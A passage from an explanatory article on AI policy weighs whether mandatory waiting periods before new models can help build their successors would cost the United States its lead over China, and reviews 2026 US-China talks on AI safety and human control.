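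The argument that delays would let China catch up is harder to answer. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, and each new model has to wait 90 days before it can help build the next. If Chinese companies don't wait, the lead is gone after two models. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, it would last for about thirteen. Amodei proposes slowing China as well, by restricting its access to advanced chips and preventing the theft of American models. President Trump refuses to put "brakes" on AI because the United States is "leading China by a lot", but a large lead would allow the United States to delay briefly and still stay ahead.

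The case for moving slowly is much weaker for measures that cause no delay, such as protecting employees who report a danger or requiring companies to disclose accidents. Neither would give a Chinese company a significant advantage.

### Talks between the United States and China

An agreement with China would answer the objection more directly than export controls. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in September 2026 and agreed to share information about the dangers of AI and to coordinate on safety. They discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The Chinese account said that AI should always remain under human control. Voice of America reported that month that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described an agreement to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, but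 that no written statement from the talks included it.

Sharing information could still help, because a government that hears about an accident in the other country can check for the same fault at home. But neither country has publicly agreed to slow anything down, and an American company deciding whether to delay its next model has no more reason than before to expect Chinese companies to wait.
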